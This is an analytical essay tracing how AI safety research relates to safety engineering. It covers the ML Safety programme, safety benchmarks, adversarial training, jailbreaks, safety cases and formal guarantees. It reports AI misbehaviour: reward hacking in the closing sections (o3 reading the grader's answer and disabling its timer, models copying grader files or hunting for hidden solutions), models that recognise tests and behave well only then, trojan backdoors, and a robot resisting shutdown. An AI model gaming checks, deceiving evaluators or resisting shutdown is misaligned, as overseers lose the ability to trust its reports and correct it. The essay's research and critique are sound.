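Francis Rhys Ward described the divide in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). He had worked in York's assurance programme and was moving to Imperial College London to study how AI can learn human values. The first community has long experience of assuring real machines, sets safety requirements, and gathers evidence that a system meets them. Its recent work included York's programme and Assured Autonomy, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The second community worries about AI that surpasses people.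 For example, a robot told to fetch coffee might resist being switched off because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and this community asks how to prevent that.

Ward wanted the communities to work together and wrote for readers who knew only one of them, which is good evidence that in 2020 someone familiar with both still thought they needed to be introduced to each other. He also listed "Concrete Problems" as a seminal overview in the second community's literature, even though two of its five problems came from outside the futurist stream. By 2020, a reader could therefore easily mistake problems from statistics and control engineering for the futurists' own.

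Control engineers who design machines to work around people also remained a separate group. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) write that this kind of control engineering, AI safety and research on fair machine learning "lack a common origin". They trace the control engineers' habit of proving that systems are safe to aerospace and similar work, and AI safety largely to fears that machines could escape control. One of them worked at Russell's centre, so the view came partly from inside AI safety.

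### Real accidents and the 2016 list

Several safety engineers complained that AI safety ignored their field, which we would not expect if AI safety had simply grown out of safety engineering.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper that Dobbe elsewhere dates to 2020, compared three of the five problems with real failures. Its example for safe exploration was a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software failed to identify her as she crossed the road. Test cars are expected to make mistakes, but the operator who was supposed to catch them was looking at a phone. Managers could review recordings of their operators but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe say that US accident investigators declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause.

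That overstates the finding. According to Dobbe's own later account, the investigators named the operator's role as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. The argument still holds, since neither is among the five problems.

They similarly argue that a working override is little use to someone who isn't paying attention. In 2016, a Tesla drove into a lorry in Florida while its Autopilot was on. The driver could have taken over at any time, so the car was "interruptible" in the technical sense, but he had come to rely on the system and did not react.

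They chose the Netflix Prize as their example of side effects. This contest to improve film recommendations led to a lawsuit over subscribers' private records. They argue that companies sometimes knowingly accept harm to others, and that data labelers may be harmed before a model makes any decision. Their example of scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, which was meant to advise on cancer treatment at a hospital in Houston. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journals. When regulators approved an important new drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, Watson's advice on lung cancer did not change. The hospital had spent $62 million, and no doctor was confident enough to use the tool on patients.

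Some of these cases fit the criticism better than others. Amodei and colleagues had defined accidents as unintended harm from poor design, so a company that knowingly trades away privacy falls outside their subject. Watson's trouble seems to have come more from poor data than from expensive supervision. But the two car crashes show that a list organised by errors in a machine's objective or training will miss causes that investigators consider decisive.

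In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) sets out system safety theory in seven lessons from Leveson. For example, operators' errors reflect the surroundings they work in, and systems drift towards higher risk under pressure to cut costs. He recommends checking that any system that controls something has a goal that includes safety limits, a means of acting, a means of observing the results, and an adequate model of what it controls.

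Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on automated risk scores. The system used improper information, contained no model of how a false accusation affects a family, and had no safeguards. A more accurate classifier would not have fixed most of these problems. Dobbe's work clearly comes from safety engineering, which he brought to AI safety as a critic. He also admits that expecting the old methods to transfer easily to AI would be naive.

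### Khlaaf on borrowed words

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thinks AI researchers have adopted her profession's vocabulary without its discipline. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argues that alignment is a kind of system requirement, because it states what people want a system to do. A developer who equates alignment with safety can declare a harmful system safe because it does what the developer intended.

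She also criticises some AI researchers for adopting techniques that reliability engineers developed for hardware, such as listing each part's possible failures and estimating how often they occur. These techniques work for parts that wear out at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and will fail again whenever the same conditions recur, so estimating a failure rate for each component does little to identify the cause.

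Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call the redefinition of established safety terms in AI "safety revisionism". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, "red-teaming" usually means getting a model to produce harmful outputs, which they consider closer to ordinary stress testing. AI companies have also begun to use "safety case" for documents that set a safety target, whereas in engineering a safety case argues that a system meets a target already set.

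Khlaaf and West's deeper complaint is that nobody has set such a target for AI. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 per million people each year, roughly the risk of everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and society should decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which are acceptable. The objection is strong, but it also applies to some careful engineering, since the 93% in the braking example came from an illustration in a guidance document.

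The distinction between alignment and safety is less sharp than Khlaaf suggests. Futurists and engineers had both noticed that a requirement can itself be the hazard, as in Yudkowsky's example of a machine built to maximise smiles. They differ over the remedy. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment however good the requirement looks, while many alignment researchers try to find a better requirement. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini resist treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, and would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety.

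### Unknown surroundings and strategic systems

People who work on advanced AI can reply that the classical methods assume a known operating environment. Khlaaf herself says that general-purpose models have no defined one, and that they have so many possible uses that assessing their risk becomes intractable. She proposes defining an operational design domain for each application. A car maker that uses a language model to explain warning lights could do this because it knows the car and roughly what drivers will ask, but the company that trained the model and sells it to everyone could not. Dobbe would answer that some systems should then not be used for some purposes at all, which is often sensible but requires somebody with the power to refuse those uses.

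The other assumption is that the system does not act strategically. The pedestrian detector does not behave differently because it is being tested, so its results on test images are a fair guide to its results on similar images on the road. That reasoning fails for a system that deceives its inspectors, like the one MIRI imagined, because its chance of failure would depend on whether anyone was testing it. ISO 21448 does not even cover deliberate attacks from outside.

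None of the accidents that Raji and Dobbe describe involved a system that acts strategically. They are good evidence about negligent companies and inattentive drivers, but not about whether a more capable machine would fail in the same way. Some engineering methods work even if the machine is dishonest. The electrical interlocks on the Therac-20 stopped the beam whatever the software commanded, and similar barriers could restrain a strategic system too, provided it could not disable them or persuade someone else to.

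## "ML Safety" as a named research programme, 2021 to 2026

Dobbe and other engineers criticised the 2016 list of problems from outside, while John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped write it, also helped revise it. In 2021 they joined Dan Hendrycks and the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini in proposing a field called "ML Safety". The four defined it as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from events so unusual that training data rarely include them. The group concentrated on problems that more capable systems would make worse, or that would otherwise get harder during the 2020s.

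"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) draws on safety engineering to argue for starting safety work early. It cites a 1984 report on military aircraft, which estimated that engineers make about three quarters of the decisions most critical to safety early in development. It also describes the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed unsafely to keep pace with its competitors, and whose two crashes killed 346 people. But the paper argues that safety methods for software will not work for neural networks, just as methods for electromechanical hardware did not work for software. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into separate modules or correct it with a short patch. The programme therefore took most of its methods from machine learning.

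### Four areas and twelve problems

| Area | Aim | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand hazards | Rare extreme events; attacks |
| Monitoring | Identify hazards | Unfamiliar inputs; misleading outputs; hidden behaviour |
| Alignment | Steer the system | Learning human values; acting on them; gaming of objectives; clarifying values; unintended consequences |
| Systemic safety (at first "external safety") | Make the system's surroundings safer | Defence against cyberattacks; better decisions by institutions |

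Robustness covers accidents as well as attacks. A car has to obey stop signs, but it should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down or one printed on somebody's shirt. Each of these cases is rare, but there are so many kinds that even enormous driving datasets had not prepared cars for them. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted researchers to study attacks beyond input changes too small for people to notice, much as Gilmer and colleagues had argued.

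Monitoring helps operators see when something is wrong with a system. If one input in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that catches 90% of the dangerous inputs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about 111 false alarms for every real one, and operators soon learn to ignore it. Monitoring also includes the search for behaviour that ordinary tests miss. An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, or trojan, so that a face recognition system admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery and otherwise works normally. Unexpected behaviour can also arise without an attacker. The language model GPT-3 learned to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although nobody had specifically trained it to. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that large research groups scan their models for dangerous abilities.

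Under alignment, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" discusses an agent that got a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. It also calls for systems that help people work out which values to pursue, and suggests starting with questions from the philosophy olympiad. Under systemic safety, it proposes applying machine learning to the world around a system, for example to patch insecure software or to help leaders make forecasts in a crisis. It points out that nuclear weapons worked reliably throughout the Cold War, but misunderstandings between governments still brought the world close to catastrophe.

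### How attacks became central

Hendrycks and colleagues present their paper as a revision of the 2016 list with five years of hindsight. They split distribution shift into two problems, surviving rare events and noticing unfamiliar inputs. They recast reward hacking as the gaming of objectives and side effects as unintended consequences. Scalable oversight is no longer a separate problem, though the paper still suggests that future systems could check statements that people can't verify in a reasonable time. Safe exploration is also gone, except for a request for systems that obey constraints and act cautiously.

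*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents to exclude attacks and misuse. In the 2021 paper, attackers appear in all four areas, and half of the twelve problems concern "adversaries and deception", according to its table of hazards. This is partly because people attack these systems and partly because an agent may exploit mistakes in its own learned reward. The 2016 paper had raised the second concern under reward hacking, and Hendrycks and colleagues made it a general argument for research on attacks, including for readers who care only about accidents.

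They also cite the 2013 evasion paper by Biggio and colleagues, whom the 2016 paper did not cite, so the influence of security research is traceable here. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly describes the 2016 paper as focusing more directly on alignment and robustness, and the later one as also covering monitoring and the wider effects of AI.

### Extinction as an engineering risk

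The 2021 paper hardly mentions existential risk. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the same four areas to it. They thought that people who worried about extinction had analysed hazards too loosely, and they offered them the vocabulary of risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, though the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by moving away from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. For AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety can reduce all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the product by people's ability to cope, and say that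 the risk becomes limitless if this ability is zero, as it might be after people lose control of a powerful AI. Since the signs don't stand for arithmetic, dividing by zero only restates that nobody recovers from a permanent catastrophe and doesn't prove that the risk is limitless.

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99.99% is four nines. If existential catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. For example, a yearly risk of one in 1,000 gives an average of 1,000 years, and one in 10,000 gives 10,000 years. They conclude that further nines remain very valuable for existential risks, whereas for most other risks some level of reliability is good enough. The arithmetic is right, but nobody could confirm by testing that an AI system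 had reached such a level. Butler and Finelli had shown that such testing is infeasible even for flight control software.

Both papers recommend several layers of defence because no single safeguard is perfect. As with the AND gates in a fault tree, the benefit depends on the layers failing independently. This is especially doubtful for a system that might look for actions that every layer would miss.

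Hendrycks and Mazeika cite three works by Leveson, whose work the 2016 paper did not draw on. Like her, they reject the idea that an accident has one root cause, and they count safety culture, commercial pressure and the cost of safety features among the factors that matter. Leveson's influence on existential risk research is therefore well documented by 2022, but this is too late to show anything about the field's origins. This broad view of causes also left them with a practical difficulty, because if research can reduce risk indirectly, almost any machine learning paper could qualify as safety research.

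### The rule on capability

A more capable model may cause fewer accidents, but it can also do more damage if somebody misuses it or loses control of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore also set a stricter test, asking researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and general capability and to show that it improves the balance between the two. They advise more cautious researchers to avoid raising general capability at all.

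Outlier Exposure, which the two had published with Thomas Dietterich in 2019, passes. It trains an anomaly detector on varied real but irrelevant data, which makes the detector much better at detecting kinds of anomaly it has never seen. Suppose a classifier scores 75 for accuracy and 80 for anomaly detection, and that among ordinary classifiers each extra point of accuracy brings one extra point of detection. If Outlier Exposure raises detection to 90 and leaves accuracy at 75, all ten points count as progress on safety. A larger network might also reach 90 for detection, but with an accuracy of 85, so it would only follow the usual trend and not improve the balance.

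Training language models on what users prefer generally fails the test. Users want better summaries, answers and computer code, so a model that learns to please them becomes more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite, among other examples, a 2022 paper on instruction-following that Schulman, Christiano and Leike co-wrote. It continued work that began with the backflipping robot, so by this test the most influential of those early joint experiments led to research that advances capability. Work on truthfulness can pass if it makes a model more honest, by stopping it from saying things it "knows" to be false. It can fail if the model states fewer falsehoods because it knows more, since that makes it more capable.

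Whether a method passes can depend on the task. Hendrycks and Mazeika judge that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues passes because it makes networks slower to train and less accurate on ordinary images. But Goodfellow and colleagues had found that their version slightly reduced errors on ordinary digits, and Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that adversarial training had improved some language models. A drawback of the rule is that methods that make a product worse pass easily, but companies have little reason to use them.

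Some researchers reply that they need more capable systems to study dangers that weaker ones don't have. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that others will build the more capable systems anyway. That is a good answer for a university group, which can wait for a company to release its next model, but a leading company has no one else's model to wait for.

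### A centre and a federal programme

Hendrycks wanted the programme to grow far beyond the people already worried about extinction. In a comment on the 2021 paper, he wrote that more than a third of machine-learning researchers should work on safety, and that the main discussions could not stay within the small effective altruism community. In 2022 he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that employs researchers, provides computing power and runs a course called AI Safety, Ethics, and Society. A workshop on ML Safety at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year offered prizes, some of them for papers that included an analysis of their bearing on existential risk.

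Public money followed in February 2023, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme offered $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, which it categorised under potential risks from advanced AI.

Judging by its wording, the call for proposals probably owes a good deal to the 2021 paper. The call begins with AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings", and the paper's abstract opens with the same three points, in the same order and nearly the same words. Both also object that developers test machine learning "pointwise", on particular cases. The call excludes projects that make systems safer mainly by improving standard measures such as accuracy,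 which is close to the rule that Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed the year before.

However, NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which was a large part of the 2021 agenda. It asked applicants to define safety for the whole system, state their assumptions about its surroundings, and provide rigorous evidence that the system meets that definition, all of which would be familiar demands to safety engineers.

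NSF later announced $10.9 million for eleven projects. Two explicitly concern AI that generates text or other content, and most of the others deal with robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning. Princeton researchers, for instance, planned a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary, as Fisac and colleagues' safety controller had done for a quadrotor. A funder worried about extinction was helping to pay for work that control engineers might well have wanted to do anyway.

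### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Hendrycks also proposed a study that applied the rule on capability to the field's own tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues published it in 2024 as *Safetywashing*, the word they used for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They combined 26 chat models' results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score captured about 71% of it. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

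The table gives some of the results. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
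| GCG | Resists attacks that follow the gradient | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A developer could improve its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model.

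Calibration shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. In its simplest form it equals

E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

where c is the model's confidence and a(c) is how often it is right at that confidence. Suppose one model always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, and another always states 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But the second term is 0.21 for the less accurate model and 0.09 for the other, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. For the square root of the first term alone, the correlation was only 20.1%.

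The results are mixed for the programme Hendrycks had helped to found. Resistance to gradient attacks and proper measures of calibration are distinct from capability. But he had also helped to create ETHICS and ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, and ImageNet-A scores had a 97.9% correlation with capability. The study is more credible because it counts against some of its own participants' earlier work. Ren and colleagues also doubt that good intentions are enough. Early research on damaged images, including that of Hendrycks and Dietterich, had used measures that adjust for a network's general accuracy, but later researchers used them less.

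Ren and colleagues' broader conclusion, that alignment theory is "counterproductive" as a guide to research, goes beyond the evidence. A high correlation shows that a benchmark can't separate safety from capability among these 26 models, but the property it is meant to measure may still matter. MT-Bench measures whether people would like an answer, which is very different from whether a system would resist being switched off. Ren and colleagues say that if dangerous exceptions persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. The weapons benchmark correlates negatively with capability, about as strongly as QuALITY correlates positively, because models score higher on it when they know less. That makes it hard to abuse for safetywashing, but a weak model can score well without any safety work.

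### Deception, and a label for two audiences

The study left out anomaly detection, trojans and transparency because they lacked well-established benchmarks. These parts of the programme matter most to alignment researchers who argue, as MIRI did in 2014, that reliable behaviour in tests proves little about a deceptive system.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI trained to win human approval might learn to deceive people because deception works. They describe simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever a monitor was watching and behaved differently afterwards. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose trojans as a small-scale model of this danger, since a trojaned network also behaves well until a particular input pattern sets off its hidden behaviour. Researchers can search for this pattern with Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method. The patterns they recover don't look like the originals,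 but they are close enough to help remove the behaviour.

Trojan research only partly addresses the problem of detecting deceptive models. Researchers who plant a trojan know what it does, so they can check whether their detector finds it. They would not have that knowledge about a model that had learned to deceive on its own. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that their trojan research may not carry over if such a model's hidden behaviour is very different from a planted trojan's. They also want methods that compare a model's statements with what its internal workings suggest it represents as true. If these methods worked, they would address deception more directly than any test of behaviour.

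Ordinary engineers could object for the opposite reason, that the label associates them with a cause they never chose. The best evidence for this objection is a 2022 post that Hendrycks co-wrote, in which he explained that much of the academic audience for the 2021 paper "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". Someone who read only the paper could therefore miss one of the main reasons for its choice of problems. Olah's account of *Concrete Problems* suggests similar reasoning about its audience.

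One reply is that Hendrycks published his reasons within a year, and that the problems exist regardless of those reasons. A power company needs software that copes with unusual conditions whatever anyone thinks about extinction. People worried about extinction could also be misled themselves. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety research to win grants.

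The four areas have lasted better than the name "ML Safety". *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adopts all four as approaches to making AI safe. But Hendrycks and Mazeika were already calling them areas of "AI safety" in 2022, as does the Center for AI Safety's course. Some researchers may still say "ML Safety" in 2026, but funders have mostly preferred other names. When Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in 2025, it called the subject "technical AI safety" and listed adversarial machine learning first among five categories. In June 2026, according to the grants website Granted AI, NSF and the US military's research agency DARPA were preparing a joint programme called AI Forge, which includes research on adversarial robustness, a subject NSF had excluded three years earlier.

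## Language models and the return of attacks and safety cases, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried to build a story-writing program that never described injuries to its characters. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second network, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence described an injury and rejected the sentence if that probability was too high. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used this harmless task as practice for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic, so it counted every injury that the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

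The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled extracts based on fan fiction. Then they paid people to write descriptions of injuries that it would miss, and had another language model paraphrase the successful ones. In a final round, the attackers got a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier with the latest attacks added to its training data.

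| Measure | Before the attacks | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a new failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The failure rate on ordinary text did not change, but the test could hardly have detected an improvement. With two failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6.3/n, or one in 390 here. Much of the reliability came from a strict threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury, and so also rejected about a quarter of the harmless text.

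The attack times are better evidence that the training helped. But the classifier may have learned partly to recognise the hired attackers' style, and Ziegler and colleagues could still use the tool themselves to get descriptions of quite direct injuries past it.

Paul Christiano proposed the project. Ziegler and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Goodfellow's and Mądry's work on adversarial examples. They let attackers write anything, as in the 2018 contest about birds and bicycles that Christiano had helped to design. The project therefore used a method from robustness research for a purpose that came from alignment research, and Christiano, who had worked on both, connected them.

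A year later, robustness researchers began studying alignment. Developers had by then trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but Nicholas Carlini and other specialists in adversarial examples found that an attacker could still get the models to comply. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) credits both Szegedy's and Biggio's groups with discovering the underlying weakness, and cites Bostrom and Russell on existential risk. The paper argues that if a misaligned model could threaten humanity, even one successful attack would be devastating, and that alignment methods that don't account for attackers are unlikely to remove that danger.

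AI systems still have this weakness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, entrants in one large competition found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. Developers have made such attacks much more laborious, but experts still consistently succeed. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues could set attacks aside by excluding them from their definition of accidents. That is harder with a chatbot, because persuading it to help with a crime is both a breach of its security and a cause of behavior its developer did not intend.

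### Safety cases for frontier models

Attacks can show that a model is unsafe, but a developer who wants to release one needs an argument that it is safe enough. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues proposed making such arguments, called safety cases, for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). Both groups pointed to the use of safety cases in established industries. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, made safety cases a research subject the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety policies. The influence of safety engineering is explicit, since the researchers cite its literature and use its diagrams.

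Engineers have doubted how much of the original method AI developers adopted along with the term "safety case". Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan work at the University of York, where Habli had helped to develop the university's method for assuring learned components. Their main objection, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is that the new safety cases start too late. A developer finishes a model, tests it, finds no dangerous behaviour and then argues that it can be deployed. In aviation, they write, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the argument.

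Feakins and colleagues also found technical slips. One published safety case attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. Another proposal recommends that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, although risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases, and Britain's defence ministry had considered and rejected them.

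Their own outline starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophe. It considers two hazardous events, help with weapons of mass destruction and deception by a model that only seems aligned, and requires evidence from development, release and later use. For weapons, the argument might be that dangerous knowledge enters through the training text, which is too large to clean completely, but that training on human preferences makes harmful answers rarer, and further training in reasoning about safety rules makes them rarer still. Someone at the company would then have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk, including a side effect of the preference training, which is that the model flatters its users more.

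Extinction is hard to fit into this scheme. Engineers usually combine a harm's probability with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that any chance of extinction, however small, would seem to make the risk infinite. They suggest the British rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution costs too much, so the rule helps only if someone first assigns the harm a finite value.

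### Hazard analysis and guaranteed safety

A safety case can only address hazards that somebody has thought of. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies' safety policies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, is such a method. Mylius applies it to a whole AI company, including its staff, monitoring programs and models.

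The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each process. For every command, they then ask whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. This can reveal failures outside the model. For example, a manager with the power to halt a release may fail to use it, use it on an urgent security fix, use it after the model is already public, or lift the halt too soon. The method can also take little staff time. Two Google engineers who tried it part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service found defects that, if corrected early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

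Mylius cites Dobbe and Khlaaf, two of AI safety's critics from engineering, who had both recommended the method for AI. They influenced work on frontier models by supplying a procedure as well as a vocabulary.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a much stronger standard, a quantitative guarantee of safety. A world model describes how the AI system can affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that the system meets the specification, either in every future the world model allows or with a stated probability. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, if possible, allow for more than could really happen.

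This is close to the theorems in the Puerto Rico agenda of 2015, which had the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". The world model corresponds to φ and the specification to ψ. Some of the same people were involved, as Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro helped write the proposal. Other contributors included Christian Szegedy, whose team discovered adversarial examples in neural networks, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

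A guarantee of this kind is only as good as its world model. Let p be the proved upper bound on the probability of harm within the model, and m the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ p + m

If p is one in a million but m is one in a thousand, the bound on the real risk is about one in a thousand, and better proofs will hardly lower it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models in a form that programs can check. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. The Singapore Consensus concludes that nobody can yet give strong guarantees about how frontier systems behave, but it sees a role for proofs about narrower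 things, such as the code that an AI writes or the software that contains it.

### When a system can recognise a test

In 2014 MIRI imagined a machine that behaves well because it knows that inspectors are watching. The Singapore Consensus cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that some frontier systems can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. It also reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, did not consider its results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 reliable evidence of alignment, because the model's output so often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test.

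Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it treats as real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1 × 10% = 1%. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Apollo reduced a measured rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. A safety case reviewer would want to know how much of that drop came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

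| Approach | Main source | If the model can recognise a test |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Robustness research | It may learn to behave well only when it suspects an attack |
| Safety case | Software assurance | Failing a test of a dangerous skill no longer shows that it lacks the skill |
| Hazard analysis of the company | System safety | The analysis still works, but monitors may report false reassurance |
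| Guaranteed safe AI | Formal verification and control theory | A proof needs no test of behaviour, but a world model learned from that behaviour may be wrong |

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about whether anything might make the evaluation results misleading. METR reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that both increased its confidence in the results. York's engineers want evidence about how a company made a model as well as how the model performed, and the checklist is a small step towards that, though it depends on honest answers from the company.

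### Reward hacking in working systems

METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning also found many cases of cheating. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had conceded that the simple systems of the time might not hack their rewards in ways that mattered. By 2025 developers routinely used reinforcement learning to train language models to write software, often rewarding them for passing automatic tests. A model can pass such tests without completing the task.

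METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to write a fast program, wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated for comparison, and returned it. The program also disabled the mechanism that measured its running time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. METR found reward hacking in only 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on a second set, where the model could usually read the scoring code.

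METR contrasts this with the boat-racing agent, which could not have detected its own misbehavior because it had no information about what its designers wanted, whereas o3 could describe what its designers wanted. The Mars lander's software also followed a faulty instruction, and a better written requirement would have saved the lander. With o3, people had stated the requirement clearly, and the fault was probably in what training had rewarded.

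*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic office and programming tasks that contained shortcuts. One task, extracting certain records from a large log, takes about eight steps if done honestly, but o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers in two steps. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model but trained mostly on examples, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, though the two models' training also differed in other ways.

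Thaman then removed some of the shortcuts, such as by hiding the grader's files. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, an 88% relative reduction, and the models completed as many tasks as before. This approach reflects engineers' long-standing preference for removing hazards through design. METR similarly recommends repairing the scoring software rather than punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

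Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models 20 tasks from large software projects, after cutting off the internet and deleting every trace of the later versions that contained the solutions. Nearly every model still searched for the solutions at some point, whether by looking for later versions in the project's history, going through the deleted data that such histories often retain, or searching the whole disk. Gui chose hard tasks, and the attempts were rarer on the easier ones. Gui also defines cheating broadly enough to include listing the computer's installed libraries, which an honest programmer might do. The study is therefore better evidence that many models search for solutions than of how often they do so in ordinary work.

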